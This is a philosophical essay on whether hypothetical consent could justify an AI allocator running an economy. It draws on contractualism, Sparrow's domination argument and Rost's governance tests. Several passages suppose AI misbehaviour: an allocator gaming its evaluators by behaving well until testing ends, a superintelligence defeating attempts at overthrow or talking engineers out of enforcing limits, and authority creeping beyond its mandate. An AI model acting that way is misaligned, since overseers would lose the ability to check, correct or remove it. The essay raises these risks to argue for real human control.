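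Koster and colleagues checked their AI system's predictions against real votes, so their study is good evidence that such a system can design a way of sharing money that people like. But it is evidence of majority support rather than general agreement. If one player starts out rich and three start out poorer, a rule can win the vote by pleasing the three, whereas the agreement premise requires the rich player to accept it too. The players also voted on a fixed rule they had tried, and did not give the AI system a right to replace it later. Koster and colleagues do not recommend government by AI.

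An opinion survey could ask people directly whether they would let an AI run the economy, but it would measure a different kind of agreement from the one a hypothetical contract requires. Respondents would know their own jobs and incomes, and each might picture a different system. If 60% said yes, that would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't show that the other 40% would have agreed behind a veil of ignorance, or that they had no reasonable objection.

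### Having an AI system work out the agreement

No experiment can put a whole population behind a veil of ignorance, so a defender might want the allocator, or another AI system, to estimate what everyone would agree to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed an ambitious version of this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would then act on those wishes where they converged.

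Predicting what people would want if they were wiser and had much longer to think might give an AI some guidance about ending a disease that everyone wants to end. It is less promising for an allocator, because two families who want the same apartment may both still want it after becoming wiser. Such predictions are also very hard to check. A researcher can compare a prediction about next week's vote with the result, but she can't interview people who have had a thousand years to think.

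In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) accept that a system can rarely work out what everyone would agree to under ideal conditions. They propose the more practical approach of approximating that agreement, with more effort when a case calls for it. Having the affected people actually negotiate takes the most effort. Simulating their negotiation takes less, and following a rule that usually gives the same result as a negotiation would takes less still.

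They suggest measuring how good an agreement is by the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash. If Δu is how much each person gains compared with having no agreement, the Nash product for n people is

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

The ideal agreement is the one with the highest product of people's gains. If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero, so the measure favors agreements that give everyone something. The system should then choose the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the cost of using it. This formula needs some further work, because the product of two people's gains in dollars is in squared dollars, and a cost in dollars can't be subtracted from that without a conversion. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to make their idea precise.

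### A dispute over a battery

Suppose an apartment building has a shared battery, and the baker has booked all of tonight's power for his freezers. He is on a long flight when the retired teacher's heating fails. Four kilowatt-hours would keep her room warm, but the building has a rule that nobody may use power that another tenant has booked. An allocator that used simulated bargaining could handle the dispute like this:

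1. *Choose a method.* Levine and colleagues tell their models to follow a rule if a case is ordinary or the stakes are low, and to simulate a negotiation if it is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate. A heating failure on a freezing night seems to qualify for a simulation.
2. *List the people affected.* These are the baker and the teacher.
3. *List the possible solutions*, including ones that nobody has suggested. The allocator could leave the booking alone, take the power for nothing, or take it and have the teacher pay for it.
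4. *Run the negotiation.* The allocator imagines that both of them are present, with perfect information and unlimited time. It estimates that losing the power would spoil $20 worth of bread and that a warm room is worth $100 to the teacher. If she pays p dollars, the baker gains p − 20 and she gains 100 − p.
5. *Reach a conclusion.* The Nash product is (p − 20)(100 − p). This is highest when p is 60, where each of them gains $40 and the product is 1,600. At a price of $30 it would be only 700. The allocator therefore gives the teacher the power and charges her $60, which it passes on to the baker.

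This result seems sensible, and the baker may well be pleased when he lands, but it depends on estimates that could be wrong. If one freezer held a wedding cake worth $150, no price would have left both the baker and the teacher better off, and the allocator would have cost the baker $90. If the teacher is poor and the allocator measures the value of a warm room by the $30 she could pay, the price falls to $25. If she could pay only $15, she would get no heat, however cold she was.

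What people would agree to also depends on what would happen without an agreement. The allocator assumed that the baker would keep the power because he had booked it. If the building's rule had given priority to emergency heating, the teacher would have got the power for nothing. She owes the baker something only because of the existing rule, and the simulated negotiation can't show whether that rule is fair. For a whole economy, the allocator would have to make a similar assumption about who owns the land and power stations, which was already a serious problem for Gauthier's bargainers.

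The actual baker might also be more difficult than the simulated one. He might hold out for $95, or refuse to let anyone touch his freezers at any price. Levine and colleagues prevent this by telling the model to imagine rational people trying to maximize mutual benefit. Such people will nearly always agree if there is a benefit to share. But this comes close to building the agreement into the description of the people, much as a defender does when she tells choosers behind the veil to assume that the allocator is benevolent.

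Levine and colleagues tested their approach with four language models on 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide whether to break a rule. In half of the cases, breaking the rule would help everyone a lot and do little harm. Models that simulated a negotiation gave the intended answer almost every time but wrote the longest responses. Models that followed rules did well only on the easier half. Models that could choose between these methods did better than with rules alone and used less computation than when always simulating a negotiation.

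This shows that the models can follow the method, but not that they can tell what people would agree to. The researchers chose the correct answers themselves, based on what would be mutually beneficial, and told the simulating models to "ignore all prior assumptions about rights, virtue, and so on". In one case, a project assistant needs an old email from the private archive of a colleague who is on an urgent family trip and can't be reached. The answer they counted as correct is to open the archive, because the colleague would also benefit if the project succeeded. Perhaps she would have agreed, but nobody asked anyone in her position. Even if she would have agreed, she might resent not being asked, like the owner of the book in Pallikkathayil's example.

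The proposal supports an AI allocator less than it may seem to. Levine and colleagues say that actual bargaining is especially important in new situations that involve many parties and require a definite agreement. Putting an AI system in charge of an economy is such a situation. An allocator that followed their approach might simulate a negotiation about the battery, but it would have reason not to rely on a simulated one about whether it should be in charge.

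### Comparing reasons instead of bargaining

In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) try to turn Scanlon's test into something a computer can apply. Their system collects the reasons each person has for or against an action and checks whether one person's reason defeats another's, rather than looking for a deal that benefits everyone.

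Each reason belongs to one person and involves one value, such as privacy or autonomy. Its weight shows how much the action matters to that person with respect to that value, and the system ignores reasons whose weight is below a threshold. In the researchers' example, a household robot knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and has to decide whether to tell his partner. His privacy has a weight of 3 and the partner's autonomy has a weight of 2. Both meet the threshold of 2, but the smoker's reason is stronger, so the robot says nothing. If he had explicitly consented to the disclosure, the system would have removed his objection before comparing the reasons. It takes actual consent as a given fact and does not infer it.

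In the battery dispute, if the teacher's health had a weight of 4 and the baker's control over his freezers a weight of 3, the allocator would give her the power. If both had a weight of 4, each reason would defeat the other and the system wouldn't reach a verdict. If forty tenants each had an objection of weight 3, the teacher would still win, because the system never adds reasons together. This follows Scanlon's original view of whether numbers count, which he has since changed.

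Whoever sets the weights has a lot of power over the result. If the baker can report his own, he can sway the result by changing his 3 to a 5. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate their preferences this way, but expect that in practice designers would usually assign the weights or a system would infer them from the context. This stops the baker from cheating, but it lets the designers or the system decide how much his shop matters to him.

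They also acknowledge that they have not yet properly explained how the strength of an argument relates to reasonable rejection. They illustrate the system with the cigarette example and report no tests on people. An advantage over simulated bargaining is that the system leaves a record. The baker can see that he lost because someone rated his control over his freezers a 3, and he can dispute that number much more easily than he could dispute what an imaginary version of him agreed to.

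### An allocator that judges its own case

An allocator that uses one of these methods to decide whether people would agree to be governed by it is judging its own case. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote a maxim from the Roman writer Publilius Syrus that nobody should do this. The maxim is usually a warning about selfishness, but it also applies to a benevolent allocator, because even an unselfish judge can make mistakes. An allocator that overestimated how much good it would do would probably also overestimate how many people would accept it.

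A more basic problem is that people don't know whether the allocator is benevolent, and its own report that they would agree to it is no evidence that it is. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that it is benevolent. A benevolent allocator would report this agreement, but so would a bad one that wanted power. The report is equally likely in both cases, so their estimate should stay at 70%. In the earlier example, Harsanyi's chooser wouldn't give up the power to dismiss the allocator unless this chance was above 80%.

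Independent checking can help, provided that bad allocators are more likely to fail. Suppose a test passes 95% of good allocators and 20% of bad ones. If the allocator passes, the chance that it is good rises to

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 92%

which is enough for Harsanyi's chooser. But a bad allocator may recognize the test and behave well until it is over. If 80% of bad allocators can pass in this way, passing raises the chance only to about 73%, and she should insist on being able to dismiss it. The value of the check therefore depends heavily on whether the allocator can fool the people doing it. They would also have to choose the tests themselves and get their data from somewhere other than the allocator.

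In the battery dispute, checkers could confirm that $60 gives the highest Nash product, look in the freezers for a wedding cake, and ask the baker when he lands whether he would have accepted the money. After a few hundred such cases, they would have a good idea of how often the allocator was wrong about people. They could also run the simulation with systems from other developers, though systems trained on similar data might make the same mistakes.

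Claims about what idealized people would agree to are much harder to check than claims about what actual people would agree to. If the allocator says that a person would have accepted its rule had he been fully rational and informed, checkers can't confirm this by asking him, because he isn't that idealized person. They can compare the allocator's answer with another system's, but the two could agree because their designers made the same assumptions about what rational people care about. Those assumptions are partly moral. For example, an auditor can't look up whether a rational person would give up political power in return for comfort.

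Yudkowsky considered letting a person look at the outcome of his procedure and veto it. This might prevent a disaster, but approval by one person, or even a committee, doesn't show that everyone else would agree. Levine and colleagues suggest that AI systems could represent different people in a debate and that a human committee could accept or reject the result. This seems a good way to catch an agreement that no actual person would want. But if the committee can reject the result, the result takes effect partly because the committee accepted it, and people will want to know who chose the committee.

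Independent checking answers the worry that the allocator is lying or has made a mistake about particular people. Someone must still decide which idealized people count, and that shouldn't be the allocator.

### Preferences that the allocator has shaped

An allocator that has run an economy for twenty years will have affected what people learn, what work they do and what they think is possible. If it then finds that nearly everyone would agree to its running the economy, this may be partly because it shaped their preferences, even if it has estimated those preferences perfectly.

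The standard example of an adaptive preference is Aesop's fable of the fox who wants some grapes, can't reach them and decides he doesn't want them. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) counts the fox's preference as adaptive only if he would now turn down the grapes even if he could have them, and if he changed his mind because he couldn't reach them rather than because he learned something about how they taste. A fox that still wants the grapes but eats something else doesn't have an adaptive preference, because he is only taking his best available option.

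Suppose an allocator closes the carpenter's workshop and gives her a comfortable income. Five years later she says that she prefers the income. If she means that she prefers it to having neither the income nor the workshop, her preference isn't adaptive, but it is also little evidence of consent. As Enoch points out, someone who chooses the best of a bad set of options hasn't consented to having only those options. The carpenter agreed to take the money without agreeing that the allocator could close her workshop, so it would be a mistake to record her as a supporter.

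She may instead have come to feel that she wouldn't take the workshop back if offered it. Enoch doesn't think this alone makes her preference any less her own. People adjust to what they can't have all the time, and it is often good for them. He thinks the problem arises when injustice toward a person has shaped her preference. His main example is a woman in a very patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. She may fully endorse this, but Enoch thinks her endorsement may only show how deep the oppression goes. When she acts on the preference, she isn't living by commitments that are really hers, so her consent may lack its usual force.

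On this account, it matters why the carpenter lost her workshop. If people had simply stopped buying handmade tables, her new preference would be like the fox's. If the allocator took the workshop unjustly, her preference is much less autonomous, and the allocator can't appeal to it in the ordinary way. How much less autonomous it is depends on how serious the injustice was and how much it contributed to her change of mind. The injustice also has to affect the preference in the right way. Enoch imagines a kidnapping victim who learns to love the piano because he is locked in a room with one, and Enoch doesn't think the kidnapping makes this preference any less the victim's own.

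This makes a defense of the allocator circular if it relies on people's later support. The defender can't know whether the carpenter's support counts without first knowing whether the allocator wronged the carpenter by closing her workshop. That depends largely on whether the allocator had the right to close the workshop, which the carpenter's support was meant to help establish. Even if everyone supports the allocator after twenty years, the defender still has to justify what it did in the first year.

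The circle is easier to escape if the allocator has treated people justly. Suppose a legislature approved the allocator, people were paid fairly for anything it took, and children learned about its failures as well as its successes. Those who grow up with it may come to like it, just as people who grow up in democracies tend to like democracy. Enoch's account gives no reason to dismiss their preference, since every preference has causes and these causes aren't unjust. But Enoch also says that if someone lied to a young musician about her prospects and she gave up music as a result, her agreement to part with her instruments may not have its full force. An allocator that hid its mistakes or exaggerated how badly markets used to work would weaken people's agreement in the same way.

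One possible safeguard is to count only the preferences people had before the allocator took over. But many of those people will have died, and it would be odd to govern their grandchildren by what they wanted. The earlier preferences may also be no more autonomous than the later ones. The cleaner may have put up with her damp room for so long that she no longer wants anything better, and if unjust housing laws kept her there, Enoch's account applies to her as well. A defender of the allocator can fairly say that people's attachment to the existing economy is also partly a product of that economy.

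But the defender can't use this to dismiss everyone who objects. An allocator might conclude that the retired teacher wants a say only because she grew up in a society that misled her about how much votes achieve. Even if this were true, her preference's lack of autonomy would not, on Enoch's view, itself be a reason to interfere with her. It would remove one objection to interfering, but others would remain, including her interest in having the last word. Enoch also warns that finding out how someone came to have a preference can be very difficult, and that trying to do so may itself be morally unacceptable.

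Enoch allows that people can make a preference their own even if it began in injustice. He doesn't give exact conditions, but he suggests that a person might have to understand how she came to have the preference and then endorse it. Someone other than the allocator could explain to the carpenter why it closed her workshop and then offer to reopen it. If she still preferred the income, her preference would be much better evidence than anything the allocator could have calculated, because she would have been free to say no.

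## Whether hypothetical consent counts when people can be asked

Someone can offer the carpenter her workshop back and hear her answer. In an emergency there may be no time to consult people, but putting an AI in charge of a whole economy would take years of lawmaking, building and testing, and most of the people concerned could easily be consulted during that time.

Suppose a government prepares an AI allocator and then asks everyone whether they accept it. A cleaner says yes and a teacher says no. Hypothetical consent adds nothing to the cleaner's actual consent, and it conflicts with the teacher's refusal. It might still matter for people who can't answer, such as those in comas, but they are a small part of the population.

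Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, gives the example of an assistant who arranges a meeting or orders furniture before the employer has requested it. The employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if she would have made the same request later, because the assistant could easily have asked her. An unconscious patient has no such complaint against her doctors, because they couldn't ask her.

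A defender may object that consultation takes time, and that each month of it keeps the cleaner in a damp room. That is a good reason to ask soon and to find her somewhere dry in the meantime, but it doesn't make the plan an emergency measure. Even a real emergency, such as the famine, justified only temporary powers. Rost writes that the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in a crisis, for at most six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis within sixteen days and resigned. But Rost also cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to expand and persist.

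Asking everyone also poses a problem, because some people will refuse. If they have to share something with everyone else, such as a power grid, the government must either give up part of its plan or overrule them. The defender will point out that governments overrule people all the time.

### Nobody agreed to markets or states either

The teacher never agreed to her country's property laws, currency or legislature. Hardly anyone else did either, and people who would have refused are taxed like everyone else. If authority requires each person's actual consent, almost no existing state has it, and neither do the property rules that markets depend on. If authority doesn't require such consent, the teacher's refusal alone can't rule out the allocator's authority.

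The defender's best argument is probably the comparison with existing legislatures. It is inconsistent to reject the allocator because some people refuse it while holding that those same people must obey a legislature they never accepted. Simmons avoids the inconsistency by denying that existing states have authority over most of their subjects, but few people want to go that far.

Still, the argument doesn't give the allocator any authority. If two landlords collect rent without leases, the second can't justify his demands by pointing to the first. A defender of the allocator has to explain what makes some institutions acceptable without everyone's consent, and then show that the allocator shares that feature.

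Rost discusses institutions that might help the argument. Voters don't elect central bankers, but legislators can question them, check whether inflation is on target, replace them and change the bank's mandate. The European Commission is also unelected, but the European Parliament, the courts and the member states can restrain it. Some theorists compare a state to a fiduciary, such as a trustee who manages money for a child. The child need not have chosen the trustee, but the trustee must act in the child's interest, and someone must be able to end the arrangement.

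If this kind of control is what makes up for missing consent, the argument from existing institutions supports only an allocator that people can supervise and dismiss. The argument also doesn't rely on hypothetical consent. A central bank keeps its authority because a legislature created it and can still change it, regardless of what people would have chosen behind a veil of ignorance.

Inheriting an institution also differs from installing one. Nobody could have consulted today's citizens before property law began, and Nagel relied on a similar point when he described political institutions as unavoidably compulsory. The people who install an allocator choose when to start, so they can ask people first. They are also responsible for the allocator in a way that someone who uses money isn't responsible for its invention.

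The difference between existing and new institutions has limits. A legislature that keeps an unjust housing law makes a choice every year, and people living under that law can object to the choice as strongly as others can object to a new system. Age doesn't give an institution authority either. If it did, people who wrongfully took power could make their rule legitimate by waiting until everyone who remembered the takeover had died. But people can decline to start a new institution, while those who object to an existing one can only reform or replace it, which imposes something on those who want to keep it.

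### A friendly master

Even if everyone agreed to the allocator, they might be agreeing to have a master. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that computers in control might keep people as pets, if people were lucky. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that being kept as pets would be a disaster however kind the owner was.

Sparrow relies on the republican philosophy of Philip Pettit, who thinks people are free only if nobody dominates them. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the agent can interfere at will and nothing forces it to respect people's interests as they themselves judge them.

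On this definition, power over someone can be domination even if it is never used. If a landlord can evict a tenant whenever he likes, she has reason to be careful what she says to him, even if he has never evicted anyone. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye as equals. Sparrow thinks people living under a superintelligence would instead have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners. The baker might stop criticizing the allocator for fear that it would give his shop to someone else.

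A defender can answer that a friendly AI would interfere with people only when doing so served their interests. Sparrow replies that people would then be free only as long as the AI allowed it. The AI might instead serve as an executive that carries out what people decide. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and they must be able to stop it if they aren't convinced. Their ultimate check is to overthrow the government, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that a superintelligent AI could defeat any such attempt.

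The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that is certain never to want to act against people. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas to their limits, but he says the AI would still dominate people as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. On his view, people would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and warns that an AI with fixed motives might also have a fixed idea of people's interests that came to differ from their own.

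This standard may be too strict. In many countries the army could seize power, yet few people would call the citizens slaves of the generals. One reason is that the generals would need the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, many of whom might refuse. An allocator that operated the power stations itself wouldn't need anyone's cooperation. How far an allocator dominates people therefore seems to depend on what it controls directly as well as on how intelligent it is.

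A defender could build on this by proposing enforceable limits. The allocator would publish assignments, but human engineers would run the grid and courts could suspend evictions. Its mandate would expire every four years unless the legislature renewed it. Pettit thinks the laws of a well-ordered republic don't dominate its citizens, because citizens can contest them. An allocator under these limits might not dominate them either, for the same reason.

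This reply is good if the limits hold. But it defends a weaker allocator than the one Sparrow has in mind, and anyone who thinks a superintelligence could talk the engineers out of enforcing the limits will not believe they would hold. The engineers would also need checks, since they could threaten to switch the allocator off unless it favored their town.

Sparrow grants that people might sometimes have reason to agree to become an AI's pets, though he calls this a threat rather than a promise. On his view, their agreement wouldn't make them free. So a defender who persuaded the teacher to sign would answer her complaint that nobody asked her, but not Sparrow's objection.

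### Knowing what one is agreeing to

People can also agree to something without knowing enough about it. Slater imagines an AI called Landru that designs laws using data about the whole population. Its proposals are so good that politicians start adopting them unchanged. When one politician goes against its advice and things turn out badly, the public votes in a referendum to hand all policymaking to Landru. Slater stipulates that Landru makes good policies, and that people would favor them if fully informed and given time to deliberate. So all of Landru's policies have hypothetical consent.

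Slater thinks authorization is still missing. He applies the philosopher Ben Colburn's account of autonomy to whole societies. Colburn holds that autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and make the decisions that shape their lives, so they are responsible for the result. People can't be responsible for a policy if they know nothing about it or the reasons for it, so Slater concludes that they can't authorize a decision unless they are sufficiently informed about it. He also thinks one referendum isn't enough, because autonomy depends on how people live over a long period. He doesn't say how often the public must decide, only that it needs more than an occasional say.

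People can be sufficiently informed without understanding everything. A patient can authorize an operation without knowing how to perform it, provided she knows what the surgeon plans to do, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. Similarly, someone deciding whether to authorize an allocator would need to know which goods it would control, how it would choose between a baker and a clinic, and how people could remove it. Slater doesn't expect every citizen to follow the AI's explanations, since those who understand them can explain them to others. But if nobody could follow the AI's reasons, people could not authorize its decisions.

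Slater's example of the assistant suggests a weaker conclusion, though. He says that if the employer has told the assistant to make important decisions for her, the assistant doesn't wrong her by making them, even if she feels that something is missing. By the same reasoning, people who understood the general arrangement could put an allocator in charge without understanding each assignment. They would lose some autonomy, but they would have little basis for complaining that they hadn't been asked.

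A defender of hypothetical consent might say that idealized people would understand the allocator completely and accept it. If actual people can also follow its reasons, someone can explain them and ask whether they accept the allocator. Otherwise, nobody can check the defender's claim about idealized people.

### Agreement now and knowledge later

A contract argument holds people to what they would have agreed to earlier, when they may have known less. This was the problem with making someone sell a painting at the price they would have accepted on Monday, and with an allocator it could last for generations.

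In the earlier worked example, Harsanyi's chooser takes the irrevocable allocator when it has a 90% chance of being good. Suppose that after ten years of strange decisions this chance looks more like 30%. The allocator now offers 5 + 85 × 0.3 = 30.5 units, about half as much as markets, and the same chooser would reject it.

A person who would once have consented to an AI allocator might refuse it now. A signed contract might hold her to the earlier answer, but hypothetical consent gives no reason to favor it over the later one. A revocable allocator largely avoids this conflict because people can act on their later answer.

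Even with actual consent, a defender of the allocator would eventually have only hypothetical consent to rely on. Suppose every adult in a country agrees to an irrevocable allocator, and adults are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 78. After thirty years, half of the adults will be people who never agreed to it, and after sixty years all of them will be.

She might compare future people to the unconscious patient, since nobody can ask them either. But doctors do only what can't wait and leave other decisions until the patient wakes up. Future people will also be able to answer one day, and their answer will make a difference only if they can still dismiss the allocator.

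The power to dismiss an allocator can also do harm. Governments give central banks some independence because elected officials are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain. Similarly, a party backed by landlords might dismiss a good allocator to raise rents. If the allocator had a fixed term and the legislature could end its mandate only every four years, a brief panic or a single election campaign would be less likely to lead to its dismissal, but people could still act on what they had learned.

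### The right to withdraw and the ability to do it

A law might let people dismiss the allocator at any time, but after thirty years they might not be able to manage without it. The engineers who balanced the grid would have retired. Food wholesalers would have closed, nobody would have recent experience of setting prices, and the courts might have lost the property records needed to settle disputes. Using the legal right to dismiss the allocator could then leave shops empty.

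Rost similarly argues that the power to override a superintelligent governor on paper isn't enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. He describes several ways an AI's authority could grow beyond its original limits. Legislatures might keep giving it new tasks because it did the old ones well. It might exceed its mandate in a crisis and get approval afterward. The boundaries between policy areas are also vague, so an AI that ran housing could find good reasons to run transport. A legislature could properly approve each extension and still end up with little left to control.

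People could lose control of the economy without ever agreeing to it. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture by an author who works at OpenAI, describes a company whose AI systems do nearly everything better than people can. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to stop intervening, and competition could push companies everywhere to do the same. Nobody would have asked the public whether it wanted machines to run the economy, because there would have been no single decision to ask about.

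Komaitis (2026) argues in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* that the early internet's structure limited domination without depending on anyone's good intentions. People could leave a service or build their own version of it, and no single company controlled who could publish. Apartments and electricity are harder to copy than websites, so an allocator could offer this kind of exit for only some of what it distributed.

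The worked example shows how much the practical ability to withdraw can matter. It assumed that people could get rid of a revocable allocator if it turned out to be bad, which would leave them with an average of 45 units. Suppose that dismissal works only with probability q and that otherwise they are stuck with 5 units, as under the irrevocable one. If a good and a bad allocator are equally likely, the expected average is

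0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (45q + 5(1 − q)) = 42.5 + 20q

This exceeds the 60 units that markets offer only if q is above 87.5%. So at even odds, Harsanyi's chooser should accept a "revocable" allocator only if she is confident that people could really remove it.

People could preserve their ability to manage without the allocator by practicing, much as hospitals test their backup generators. Engineers might run the grid without it for one week each year, and some towns might keep ordinary housing markets. This practice would take resources, and it would look pointless if the allocator worked well. But a country that stopped practicing would gradually lose the ability to remove the allocator, even if its laws still allowed removal.

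### Rost's framework

Rost asks whether even a carefully limited superintelligence could govern acceptably. In the case he examines, an AI much more capable than any human or human institution has a defined role in government, and a constitution restricts it to a particular area, such as monitoring compliance with treaties. Lower levels of government keep all their other powers. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the AI's role, and they must reauthorize it periodically. He also assumes the AI at least tries to do its job.

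Rost applies six tests, treating each as a necessary condition, and finds structural failures even in a case of limited authority. An AI that allocated goods across a whole economy would have much wider authority.

| Test | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can people make it explain itself and impose sanctions? | Depends on technical progress |
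| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though Rost considers this contested |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't do the job? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

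Rost thinks several of these protections would fail together. When a central bank explains itself poorly, legislators can still check the inflation figures and replace its leaders. But if an AI is far more capable than its overseers, they may be unable to follow its reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions, all because they can't evaluate it independently.

Rost recognizes that because his tests come from democratic and republican theory, an AI that people can't understand might fail them by definition. He replies that the tests aren't rigged, since they give varied results for existing institutions. This only partly answers the objection, because the AI fails for being beyond human understanding, and none of those institutions is. The paper contains no experiments, and Rost discloses that he directs an organization that studies the governance of advanced AI.

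His framework is still useful here because none of its conditions requires every person's consent, so the defender can't dismiss it by pointing out that nobody consented to markets. It requires powers to override and reauthorize that people actually exercise, and a claim about what they would choose behind a veil of ignorance can't give them those powers.

### Demands for humanity's consent

Developers of advanced AI already face the complaint that they haven't asked for people's consent. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris as saying that six people are deciding the future for eight billion "without their consent". According to Harris, leaders of the top AI companies believe there is an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies, and are willing to take that risk.

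An argument from hypothetical consent could easily approve a bet with an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance of human extinction. If death counts as 0 and life under markets as 60, Harsanyi's chooser accepts the bet whenever utopia is worth more than 75, since 0.8 × 75 = 60. Many actual people would presumably refuse a one-in-five chance of extinction for a life only a quarter better than the one they have.

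The physicist Anthony Aguirre comes closest to addressing an AI allocator. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he wants to stop the development of autonomous AI that is generally smarter than humans and build controllable tools instead. He allows that people may eventually choose to create more independent systems that resemble "wise and powerful benefactors", but says humanity as a whole should make such an irreversible decision deliberately, after developing the science and institutions to do it safely.

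Aguirre also leads the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, which considers the ban futile and potentially dangerous, reports that the statement would lift it only once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Aguirre says that AI developers haven't asked humanity whether this is acceptable, but that the institute did and people said no. He is referring to the institute's own poll, which deserves some caution because the institute campaigns for the ban. Still, people's actual answers are at least evidence against a claim that they would agree.

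Strong public support is also much less than everyone's consent. A majority could support superintelligence while the teacher refused it, and she would be in the same position as she is now with the legislature. If "humanity's consent" means agreement from all eight billion people, nobody will get it. The demand is more reasonable if it means that developers shouldn't make an irreversible decision for everyone before the public has had an informed chance to stop them.

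Some opponents of superintelligence want a ban because of a danger that even unanimous consent wouldn't remove. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, wants governments to prohibit it worldwide because it could kill everyone, and he welcomes a bill to ban it that Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament in September 2026. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, objects instead to the transfer of control itself. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he thinks people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI.

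Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* calls it tyranny to build superintelligence without people's permission. The essay predicts that the public would probably vote to end the project, partly on the grounds that half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. This is weak evidence, since people can worry about a technology and still want it. The essay is more convincing when it rejects the promise that democracy will flourish once superintelligence arrives. If an allocator were already running the economy, people could vote to remove it only if they could still run the economy themselves.
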